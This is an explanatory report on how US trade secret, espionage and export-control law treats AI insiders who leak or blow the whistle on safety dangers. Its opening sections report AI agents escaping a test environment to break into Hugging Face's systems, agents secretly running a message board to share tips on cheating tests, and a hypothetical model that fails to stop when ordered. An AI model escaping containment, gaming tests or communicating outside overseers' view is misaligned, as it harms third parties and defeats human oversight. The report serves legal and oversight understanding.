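# AI Leak Laws and Safety Whistleblowing in the United States, the European Union and China

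## Leaks, whistleblowing and the secrets of AI companies

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) keep much of what they know about their systems secret. In the United States, the European Union and China, trade secret law, national security law and export controls can punish people who disclose such knowledge without permission, sometimes with prison. Whistleblower laws protect some of the people who report danger or wrongdoing at work. These laws conflict when an insider learns that an AI system is dangerous and the proof is secret. An insider may be a current or former employee, a contractor, or an outside tester with access to the company's non-public information.

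### What insiders know

Before a company releases a model, its staff test what the model can do, including whether it can break into computers or help someone build a weapon. They also keep logs of what it did when something went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, discusses two parts of these logs that help investigators find a cause: the tools the agent used, such as a web browser, and its "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Staff also know how the company trained the model and which holes in the company's computer security are still unfixed. Fewer have access to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

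Little of this reaches the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with gaps in what companies disclose about their data, their safety and security practices, and their pre-release tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 cases of misbehaviour from public documents in its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. All 24 came from material that Anthropic or OpenAI had chosen to publish, and METR often found the published details too thin to grade a case with confidence.

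Insiders also tend to know about problems first. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May, some six weeks earlier, that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not see the significance of what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

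According to The Decoder, METR later listed what an independent investigator would have to establish in such a case, including which safeguards were running, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Nobody can establish this without access to the company. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access for six days, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings subject to the company's redactions, so outside testers also hold secrets. The report states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

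In a second OpenAI case, earlier in 2026, the company's agents took over a largely dormant German wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in their tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Nolan found that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode, though the EU's AI Act may have. The Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and two days to report the most serious ones. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI as saying it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

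### Why companies and governments want secrecy

AI companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. A training method may have cost a company a lot of money to find, and the law treats it as a trade secret if it has value because it is not generally known and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights are also worth stealing. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, which found that spies from China, Russia and Persian Gulf states were targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. It found that corporate competitors were spying on them too. Publishing details of an unfixed security hole is dangerous because a precise description of it can be used as instructions for exploiting it.

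Other reasons for secrecy don't benefit the public. A bad test result can bring lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, so a company that can choose what to disclose has a strong incentive to leave it out. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argue that under voluntary rules an AI company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Their job is to help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the wiki episode fits their description fairly well. The practical difficulty is that the same confidentiality policy usually covers training methods, security holes and embarrassing test results.

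Governments, too, fear theft. US military investigators say they help technology companies guard against foreign spies, but *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some executives said the help is often one-sided. Governments also see AI models as something close to weapons. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models just after their release, and that Anthropic shut off access to them. Export controls let a government require a licence before anyone shares a technology abroad or with certain foreigners. A government can also classify information, formally designating it as secret for national security.

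### When a leak is also whistleblowing

A leak is a disclosure of secret information that the holder of the secret has not authorised, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. An engineer who sells training code to a competitor is leaking, but she is not a whistleblower because she isn't reporting any danger or wrongdoing. If she tells her manager about a failed safety test through the company's reporting procedure, she is whistleblowing, and it is not a leak because the company has authorised the disclosure. If the manager does nothing and she takes the secret test results to a regulator without the company's consent, she is doing both.

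People who argue about a real case tend to pick one word, "leak" or "whistleblowing", and ignore the other. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though the company was "firing whistleblowers", as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026).

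The three researchers denied having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and Korbak said that talking to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They were in effect claiming that the company had authorised the contact, so no leak took place. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave few details. Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would ordinarily keep secret. Outsiders could not tell which account was right without knowing what the researchers had passed on and to whom.

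Even a genuine whistleblower may have no legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, pointed out that California law protects workers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thought it probably should not cover disclosures to outside safety groups. A protected disclosure is one whose content, recipient and manner all meet the conditions of a whistleblower law, and much of what people ordinarily call whistleblowing fails at least one of those conditions.

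### Three sources of liability

Criminal law is the most frightening because the state prosecutes and the penalty can be prison. A former Google engineer named Ding is appealing his conviction for stealing the company's AI trade secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Separate criminal laws protect government secrets. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a contractor for allegedly passing national defence information to a person who repeatedly posted classified material to an online publication, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026).

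In a civil case, the holder of the secret sues for money or a court order. If an engineer leaves an AI company and takes its training code to a start-up, the company can sue her. It can also sue the start-up if the founders knew where the code came from, even though they never promised the company anything.

Contract liability comes from a promise the insider made. Employers commonly ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which can cover far more than trade secrets, and some agreements go beyond confidentiality. OpenAI employees once felt pressed to sign a promise not to disparage the company in order to keep shares they had already earned, as Wilson, Gibson and colleagues recount in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025). OpenAI dropped those agreements in 2024. That year, 13 current and former AI company employees protested against such contracts in an open letter, "A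 Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A contract can silence people even if nobody enforces it. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee said they believed that reporting to the government would have breached the agreements they had signed. An employer can also act faster by dismissing the person, which most American employers can do without going to court or giving much of a reason.

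### Three kinds of shelter

Protection from retaliation addresses that last threat by forbidding an employer to dismiss or otherwise punish someone for a protected disclosure. Under American aviation law, for example, a mechanic who is fired for telling her airline or the federal government about an air safety problem has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor. Laws of this type usually require only a reasonable belief, meaning that she had good grounds for the report even if it proves mistaken. Investigations can be very slow. Wilson and colleagues note that the department took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, who had reported safety problems at the aircraft maker Boeing.

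Immunity means that a person cannot be held criminally or civilly liable for a disclosure. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal statute of 2016, gives employees immunity under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity does not cover disclosing the same secret to a newspaper.

A defendant can raise a public-interest defence only after a prosecutor has brought a charge or a company has sued. The defendant then argues that the disclosure did the public more good than harm. For example, if a chemist is prosecuted for giving a reporter secret papers showing that a factory is poisoning a river, a court in a country that allows the defence may acquit him, but only after a trial.

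None of these protections can replace the others. A law that bars an employer from firing a researcher may not protect her from prosecution. Immunity from trade secret claims does not protect against a charge of leaking classified information. The public-interest defence can in principle cover disclosures that the other two miss, including some to the press, but it offers the least certainty to someone deciding whether to speak.

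### A researcher with a warning

A researcher at an American AI company might learn that an unreleased model can leave its test environment and attack outside systems, and that her company is still using the model for its own work. As far as she knows, nobody outside has come to harm, and the company has not clearly broken any law. The example is realistic because, in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the model chiefly responsible was used only inside the company and attacked an outside firm during a test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other models to reach comparable abilities soon.

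The lack of a clear breach is also realistic. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered OpenAI's incidents.

The researcher holds four items, which differ in how much they prove and how much damage they could do in the wrong hands.

| Item | Use to someone who wants to stop the danger | Use to a competitor or attacker |
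|---|---|---|
| A bare warning that the model can get out and attack | Grounds for asking the company questions | Almost none |
| Test results: what the model did, how often, with which safeguards on | Evidence that the warning is true | A measure of how capable the model is |
| A description of the training method | A way to look for the cause and judge a proposed fix | A cheaper route to a similar model |
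| The weights, with working attack details | A way to reproduce the behaviour | The model itself, and the means to repeat the attacks |

Proof and damage both increase down the table, but at different rates. The test results add most of the proof at fairly small risk, while the weights add a great deal of risk and little that most recipients could use. Wilson and colleagues make a similar distinction in law, suggesting that a company's safety processes might count as trade secrets but that the outcome of such a process, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not. The distinction will be less clear in practice, because a detailed enough result reveals something about the method behind it.

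She is also considering five recipients. Her manager could have the model switched off the same afternoon and may already have access to everything she has, but may also be the person who decided to keep using it. A regulator can investigate and keep a secret, if any regulator has authority over this kind of danger. A member of Congress can ask questions in public and press for hearings, but cannot order a company to do anything. After the Hugging Face incident, Casar and his colleague Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. An insider could have told them, but the company refused to answer, according to Ryan.

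The fourth possible recipient is a foreign government's AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Its staff might understand her test results better than anyone in Congress, but sending them a technical description could count as an export that needs a licence. The last is a journalist, who can force a company to act, as Reuters did over the German wiki. But competitors and foreign intelligence services can also read whatever a newspaper prints. Even Wilson and colleagues, who want much stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, would let them take trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public.

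## Trade secret theft in US criminal law

If the researcher takes any of her four items out of the company, its lawyers can accuse her of trade secret theft, a federal crime. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the offences of economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) and theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832). Both cover the same physical acts. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, these include stealing a secret, copying, photographing, uploading or communicating it without authorisation, and receiving it while knowing it was stolen. Attempts are also crimes, as are conspiracies once one of the conspirators acts on the plan.

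A researcher who forwards a confidential test report to her private email account may therefore have already done the physical act the crime requires. Whether she has committed a crime depends on whether the report contains a trade secret and on what she meant to achieve.

### What counts as a trade secret

Almost any business or technical information can qualify as a trade secret. Section 1839, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for these crimes, covers financial, scientific, economic and engineering information in any form, including methods, designs and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. An archived Department of Justice manual for federal prosecutors, *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls the definition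 "very broad".

An AI company with ordinary security will usually meet the first condition. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of the Google engineer Linwei Ding lists Google's measures: guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor login, logs of file transfers, limits on who could open sensitive files, and an employment agreement in which every employee promised to hold confidential information "in strict confidence". The same measures would cover a report on a failed safety test if the company stored it on the same network.

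The law treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as proper means of learning a trade secret, so an outsider who finds a dangerous flaw by lawfully testing a public model has not stolen one. If any customer could easily find the same flaw, it may not be a trade secret. An unreleased model is different because outsiders cannot test it.

### Whether a safety failure can be a trade secret

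Suppose the researcher's test report records that the model broke out of its test environment in 12 of 200 runs (invented figures). The company has kept the report secret, so the dispute would be about whether the report has economic value.

The company has a reasonable argument because the report is technical information that a competitor could use. Knowing that a particular training method produces a model that attacks outside systems would save the competitor from having to discover this itself. Lawyers call this kind of secret "negative know-how". The report also shows how capable the model is. The definition covers people who could gain from the "disclosure or use" of the information, so the company could also argue that a competitor would gain simply by telling customers about the failure.

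The researcher's lawyer would answer that the company is confusing the value of the information with the value of hiding it. A report of a failed test may be worth a great deal to the company while customers and regulators do not know about it, but so may a report that a factory is poisoning a river. If that kind of value were enough, a company could turn any embarrassing fact into a trade secret by keeping it hidden.

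A 2016 amendment gives this answer some support. Before then, the information had to be valuable because "the public" did not know it. Congress replaced "the public" with another person who can obtain economic value from the information. Information about a danger therefore fits the definition less well than it did if its value comes from keeping it from the people at risk, who want to avoid harm, not make money. But the amendment doesn't settle the matter, since competitors may be able to make money from the same report.

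The most sensible line is between the fact of a failure and the engineering detail behind it. A competitor could learn very little of use from "The model can get out and attack", but much more from a full report with the prompts, the tools and the safeguards that failed. Wilson and colleagues' distinction between a safety process and its outcome supports this line. Still, an insider can't know in advance where a court would draw it, and she will often have a single document that contains both the fact and the detail.

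### What the defendant must intend

The two crimes differ mainly in their mental element. In both, the person must act knowingly, but a prosecutor must also prove the following.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one; the defendant must intend or know this | Anyone other than the owner; the defendant must intend an economic benefit |
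| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The defendant must intend it or know it will follow |
| Maximum for a person | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

Section 1832 is hard to apply to whistleblowing because it requires intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A researcher who gives test results to a regulator may know that the company will suffer, but she does not intend anybody to make money from its secret. The same is largely true if she gives them to a journalist to warn people. The fact that newspapers sell copies would give a prosecutor only a weak argument that she intended the newspaper to benefit economically.

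Section 1831 is more dangerous to her than its title suggests. It requires neither economic benefit nor harm to the owner, and it applies to friendly governments as well as hostile ones. If she sends a technical description to the British government's AI Security Institute, she may well know that it will help the British government understand the model, which the wording of the offence covers. A prosecutor might never bring such a case. Her lawyer could argue that she meant to benefit everyone, including Americans, but benefiting others as well is not a defence under the section.

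It also would not matter that the institute had never asked her for anything. Ding argued before his trial that prosecutors could not charge him with espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because section 1831 contains no such requirement. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit had reached the same conclusion in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024).

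Prosecutors can often bring other charges alongside trade secret theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* lists several, including computer fraud, wire fraud and violations of the National Stolen Property Act. It adds that the Economic Espionage Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US national or if someone takes a step towards the crime inside the United States. Breaking export controls on technology is a separate offence.

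A civil suit is easier to bring than any of these prosecutions. Under the civil definition, which Congress added in 2016, a person misappropriates a trade secret if she discloses it without consent and knew, or had reason to know, that she had acquired it under a duty to keep it secret. The company does not have to show that she wanted anyone to profit. An engineer who gives a training method to a newspaper for unselfish reasons is therefore unlikely to be guilty of theft under section 1832, but she could easily lose a civil case.

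### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding's case is a typical prosecution under the Act. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the Department of Justice, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account over nearly a year, starting in May 2022. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, the systems that link thousands of chips together, and the software that runs them as one machine.

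Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had also founded a company in China, Zhisuan. A document he circulated there mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China that December, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if he was at work.

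When Google noticed a new batch of uploads that month, Ding told its investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything and did not mention his earlier uploads. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and the FBI searched his home on January 6.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. At trial, his lawyer, Grant Fondo, argued that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

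On August 20, 2026, Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions and acquitted him of those charges because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge wrote that there was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state, and that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", in a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* notes that they carried up to ten years each.

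The sentence was far below that. On September 1 Chhabria gave Ding one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). That article puts the fine at $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to him.

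Ding was not a whistleblower. He warned nobody of a danger, the engineering documents he took had no bearing on one, and he stood to gain from them. But a frightened whistleblower might also copy files to a private account, keep them for months while she made up her mind, and say when the company caught her that she wanted evidence. Juries have to infer intent from conduct, so a whistleblower who acted as Ding did will have trouble proving that her intent was different. She is in a much better position if she took a few relevant documents and gave them promptly to a lawyer or an official.

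### Bills that would widen the law

Members of Congress want to make cases like Ding's easier to win. Representative John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 9789, the *Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act of 2026*, on July 20, 2026, and Senators John Cornyn and Tom Cotton joined him in proposing the change. Under section 1839, a company now counts as a "foreign instrumentality" only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. The bill would extend the term to any entity domiciled in a "foreign adversary country".

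In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Cornyn, Cotton Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026), Moolenaar complained that spies escape justice on "the technicality of what counts as a 'foreign instrumentality'". Cornyn justified the bill by saying that Chinese companies are never really private because all of them are beholden to the Communist Party. A week earlier, the Justice Department had dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and its subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

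Chhabria threw out the espionage counts against Ding because prosecutors had proved no link to the state. Had the bill been law, any company in China would have counted as a foreign instrumentality, so an intent to benefit Zhisuan would have been enough. The bill would in effect raise the maximum sentence for the same conduct from 10 years to 15.

The bill would also extend section 1831, which is already the worse offence for whistleblowers because it requires no economic motive. Suppose an American researcher discovers that a training method used in both the US and China makes models deceptive, and she warns a friend at a private Chinese AI company. If the warning contains a trade secret, a prosecutor today would have to show that she knew or intended that the Chinese state, or a body it dominates, would benefit. The bill would treat her friend's employer as such a body.

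The other bill, H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, targets copying by outsiders through "distillation", in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in April 2026, with Moolenaar as a co-sponsor. It would create a public list of foreign attackers and authorise sanctions against them, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The government could also put them on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously. In August, four senators introduced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*.

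H.R. 8283 threatens insiders less. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) describes its targets as foreign entities that illicitly access a model's technical characteristics to build or improve another model, and a researcher reporting a danger does neither. Foreign outside testers have slightly more reason to worry. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) broadly supports the bill but objects that its definition of model extraction is too broad and relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. A foreign tester who sends a model thousands of hostile questions may breach those terms, but she is not building a competing model if she only publishes a safety report.

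Neither bill's official title mentions whistleblowers, nor does FDD Action's summary of H.R. 8283. The stated purpose of H.R. 9789 is to amend the definitions in section 1839, which would leave the whistleblower immunity in section 1833 unchanged. But that immunity has never covered disclosures to foreigners, so the bill would expand the crime to more disclosures that the immunity doesn't protect.

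### The whistleblower immunity, condition by condition

Congress added the immunity in 2016 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act to stop employers from using the threat of a trade secret suit to "bully whistleblowers or other litigants", a phrase the law firm Troutman quotes in its account of the Act. The immunity protects an individual from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law if the disclosure meets all of the following conditions.

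The disclosure must be made in confidence. An insider who hands a document to an official in a private meeting and asks the official to keep it secret should meet this condition, but an insider who posts the document online and sends the official a link does not.

To qualify for immunity, the insider must disclose the trade secret to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney, who need not be her own. She may reach the official "either directly or indirectly", so she can probably use an intermediary. But an AI safety nonprofit is not an official, so if the disclosure goes no further than the nonprofit, she has immunity only if she made it to a lawyer on its staff. The immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials.

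The insider's purpose must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Because the violation need only be suspected, she doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law, or even be right about it. But if a researcher shows secret documents to her lawyer partly to report a crime and partly to get a better severance payment, the company could argue that reporting was not her sole purpose.

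An individual can also include a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, so the public cannot read it. If she sues her employer for retaliation over her report, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant, or refer there to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who was not notified.

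It is unclear whether the immunity covers disclosures to Congress. The provision does not name Congress, but a member of Congress is a federal official in the ordinary sense of the words. The history of the section supports that reading. Before 2016 it protected reports only to a government entity with "lawful authority with respect to that violation". That limit, which Congress removed, would have made it harder to argue that reports to legislators were protected, because they investigate but cannot prosecute. But Senator Patrick Leahy explained the new provision as protecting disclosures "to law enforcement or an attorney", as Troutman records, and a company would certainly quote him. The safer view is that a confidential conversation with a congressional investigator about a suspected crime is probably covered, and that public testimony containing the secret is not, because it isn't in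 confidence.

A disclosure to the press has no immunity, because a journalist is neither an official nor an attorney. It also doesn't count as disclosing the secret "indirectly" to an official, because an official who reads the secret in the newspaper has not received it in confidence.

### Dangers that break no law

The immunity's worst gap for AI safety is that it covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. Our researcher believes that the model is dangerous but that the company has probably done nothing illegal. If she gives secret test results to a federal official and says so, the immunity does not apply, no matter how careful she is or how serious the danger.

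She may be able to narrow the gap by asking a lawyer. The immunity covers investigating a suspected violation, and she could reasonably suspect one without being sure. The company may have told investors or a regulator that its safeguards worked, which could be fraud if it knew they did not, or the model may already have broken into somebody's computers. A lawyer needs to see the evidence to tell her whether any of this is illegal, and showing it to him for that reason fits the immunity well. However, if he concludes that the company has broken no law, she can no longer say that she suspects a violation, and she has no immunity for then going to the regulator.

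An insider who suspects a trivial breach of a state labelling rule can therefore lawfully give an official the trade secrets that bear on it, while an insider who thinks the company might lose control of a model may have to keep quiet. Many anti-retaliation laws have a similar condition. Some reformers want to extend the immunity to disclosures about serious dangers that break no law.

### How much an insider may take

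The immunity covers disclosing a trade secret but does not mention copying or keeping one, and section 1833 preserves liability for acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so an employer can still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. Courts have therefore had to decide how many documents a whistleblower may take, and their decisions have been inconsistent.

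In Unum v. Loftus, a 2016 case in Massachusetts, security cameras filmed Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurer Unum, leaving the office with boxes of documents. He gave them to his lawyer and asked the court to dismiss Unum's suit, arguing that he had immunity. The judge refused because Loftus had to support that defence with facts, and at that early stage the court did not know what the documents contained, whether he had given all of them to the lawyer, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. The court also ordered him to give up the documents. On this approach, an insider may have to defend a lawsuit even if the immunity lets her win in the end.

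A Pennsylvania court was more generous in 2018. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer countersued, alleging that she had kept trade secrets on a company laptop and disclosed some to her lawyer. The judge found that the immunity covered the disclosure. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes this as the first time a court had applied the immunity. The manager had made the disclosure under a court order, so the case is a weak precedent for someone who copies files on her own initiative.

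In 2011, before the immunity existed, a federal appeals court in California ruled against an employee in Cafasso v. General Dynamics because she had taken too many documents. Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a defence contractor, of defrauding the government. When she learned that the company was eliminating her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, including other companies' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order. The company sued her for breaching her confidentiality agreement and won. The court saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers who take documents, but it said that they would have to show why they reasonably needed the documents, and Cafasso had taken far too many to do that.

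Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, an online bank in San Diego, did better after he copied bank documents and took his suspicions to federal regulators. In October 2015 he sued the bank for retaliation, and days later BofI sued him, partly for breach of confidentiality. In 2017 the judge declined to throw out his defence that public policy protects whistleblowers, and looked at whether he had good reason to take the particular documents. In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million for retaliation. He could at least connect the documents to the specific misconduct he was reporting, which Cafasso could not do for thousands of files that she had barely sorted.

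None of these cases concerned AI, and two were decided more on contracts and public policy than on section 1833. But they give an insider fairly clear guidance. She should take only documents that her job already lets her open and that are relevant to the suspected violation, and give them to a lawyer without keeping copies.

Of the researcher's four items, the bare warning is the easiest to disclose. It is probably not a trade secret, so she hardly needs the immunity, though her contract may still forbid the warning. The test results may well be a trade secret, at least in detail. She can show them in confidence to a lawyer or an American official if she suspects a violation of law. If she suspects only a danger, she is unlikely to be prosecuted for theft, but the company could sue her. The training method is almost certainly a trade secret, and she would have to explain why an official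 needed a full description of it when the test results already proved her point. The weights are the riskiest to disclose. Copying them might mean getting around the company's access controls, which the immunity does not excuse, and would look much more like theft than like gathering evidence. She would do better to tell the official that the weights exist and where the company keeps them, and let the government demand them.

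## National security secrets and export controls in the United States

An insider who discloses information that the government also controls may break espionage, nuclear or export law, even if her employer approved the disclosure.

These laws apply to AI research only when a company works for the government, seeks certain patents, handles nuclear weapons knowledge or shares technology with foreigners. Most AI research stays outside them most of the time, but a company's staff may not always know when one of them applies.

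### Classification

The president sets the rules for classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The official must also be able to describe how disclosure could damage national security. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but an official who wants to do so can usually give a permitted reason instead.

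The ownership condition keeps much private AI research from being classified. If a company trains a model with its own money and finds that the model can attack computer networks, the government cannot classify that result just because it is dangerous. Reporting the result to the government does not make the company's own copy classified, but the government can classify its own analysis of the report. An insider with a security clearance who reads that analysis knows both a classified and an unclassified version of nearly the same fact, and she may have trouble proving which one she passed on.

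Government contracts are the most common way for a company's knowledge to become classified. In a classified contract, the agency tells the company which information to protect and at what level. Project staff need clearances and must sign a non-disclosure agreement that binds them for life. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though work under these contracts isn't necessarily classified. If a team adapts a model for a classified military system and finds that it sometimes fails to stop when ordered to, that finding may be classified, even though the same failure in the commercial version would be a trade secret at most.

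### The Espionage Act

The main criminal law against leaking government secrets, 18 U.S.C. § 793, dates from 1917, before the modern classification system. It protects "information relating to the national defense", whether or not the information is classified. Courts have read the phrase broadly but have generally required that the government closely held the information. The section therefore probably does not cover a private company's own test results until the government has taken some control of them.

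An insider who lawfully holds defence information commits a crime if she wilfully gives it to someone who is not entitled to receive it. If she passes it on by word of mouth, prosecutors must also prove she had reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. If she hands over documents, courts have generally required proof only that she acted wilfully. Each count carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

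A good motive is not a defence to a charge of leaking national security secrets. In 1984 Samuel Morison, a US naval intelligence analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to *Jane's Defence Weekly*. He argued that Congress had written the law for spies, not for people who talk to the press, but a federal appeals court rejected this in 1988. Reality Winner, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, gave journalists a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 63 months in prison in 2018. Judges can consider motive in sentencing. A bill named after Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would let defendants raise a public-interest defence.

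A separate section, 18 U.S.C. § 798, protects secrets about codes and the interception of communications, and also carries up to ten years in prison. If the defendant knowingly and wilfully gave the information to an unauthorised person, a prosecutor need not show that she expected any harm. The section defines classified information as anything a US agency has "specifically designated" for restricted distribution for national security reasons, and doesn't repeat the executive order's condition about ownership. That could matter a good deal to an AI company whose models are good at breaking codes. People may give such information to a congressional committee, but only if the committee first makes a "lawful demand".

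### Secrecy orders on patents

A company can also bring its own invention under government secrecy by applying for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in the work. An order lasts a year, and the office can keep renewing it. Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention, or material information about it, faces up to two years in prison, whatever their reasons.

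In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. He and the university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months. An AI company can avoid such orders by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents, as many companies prefer to do anyway.

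### Knowledge that is secret from its creation

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership condition. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or the production of the material they need, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted even if no official has examined it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a weapon design on her own may not publish it.

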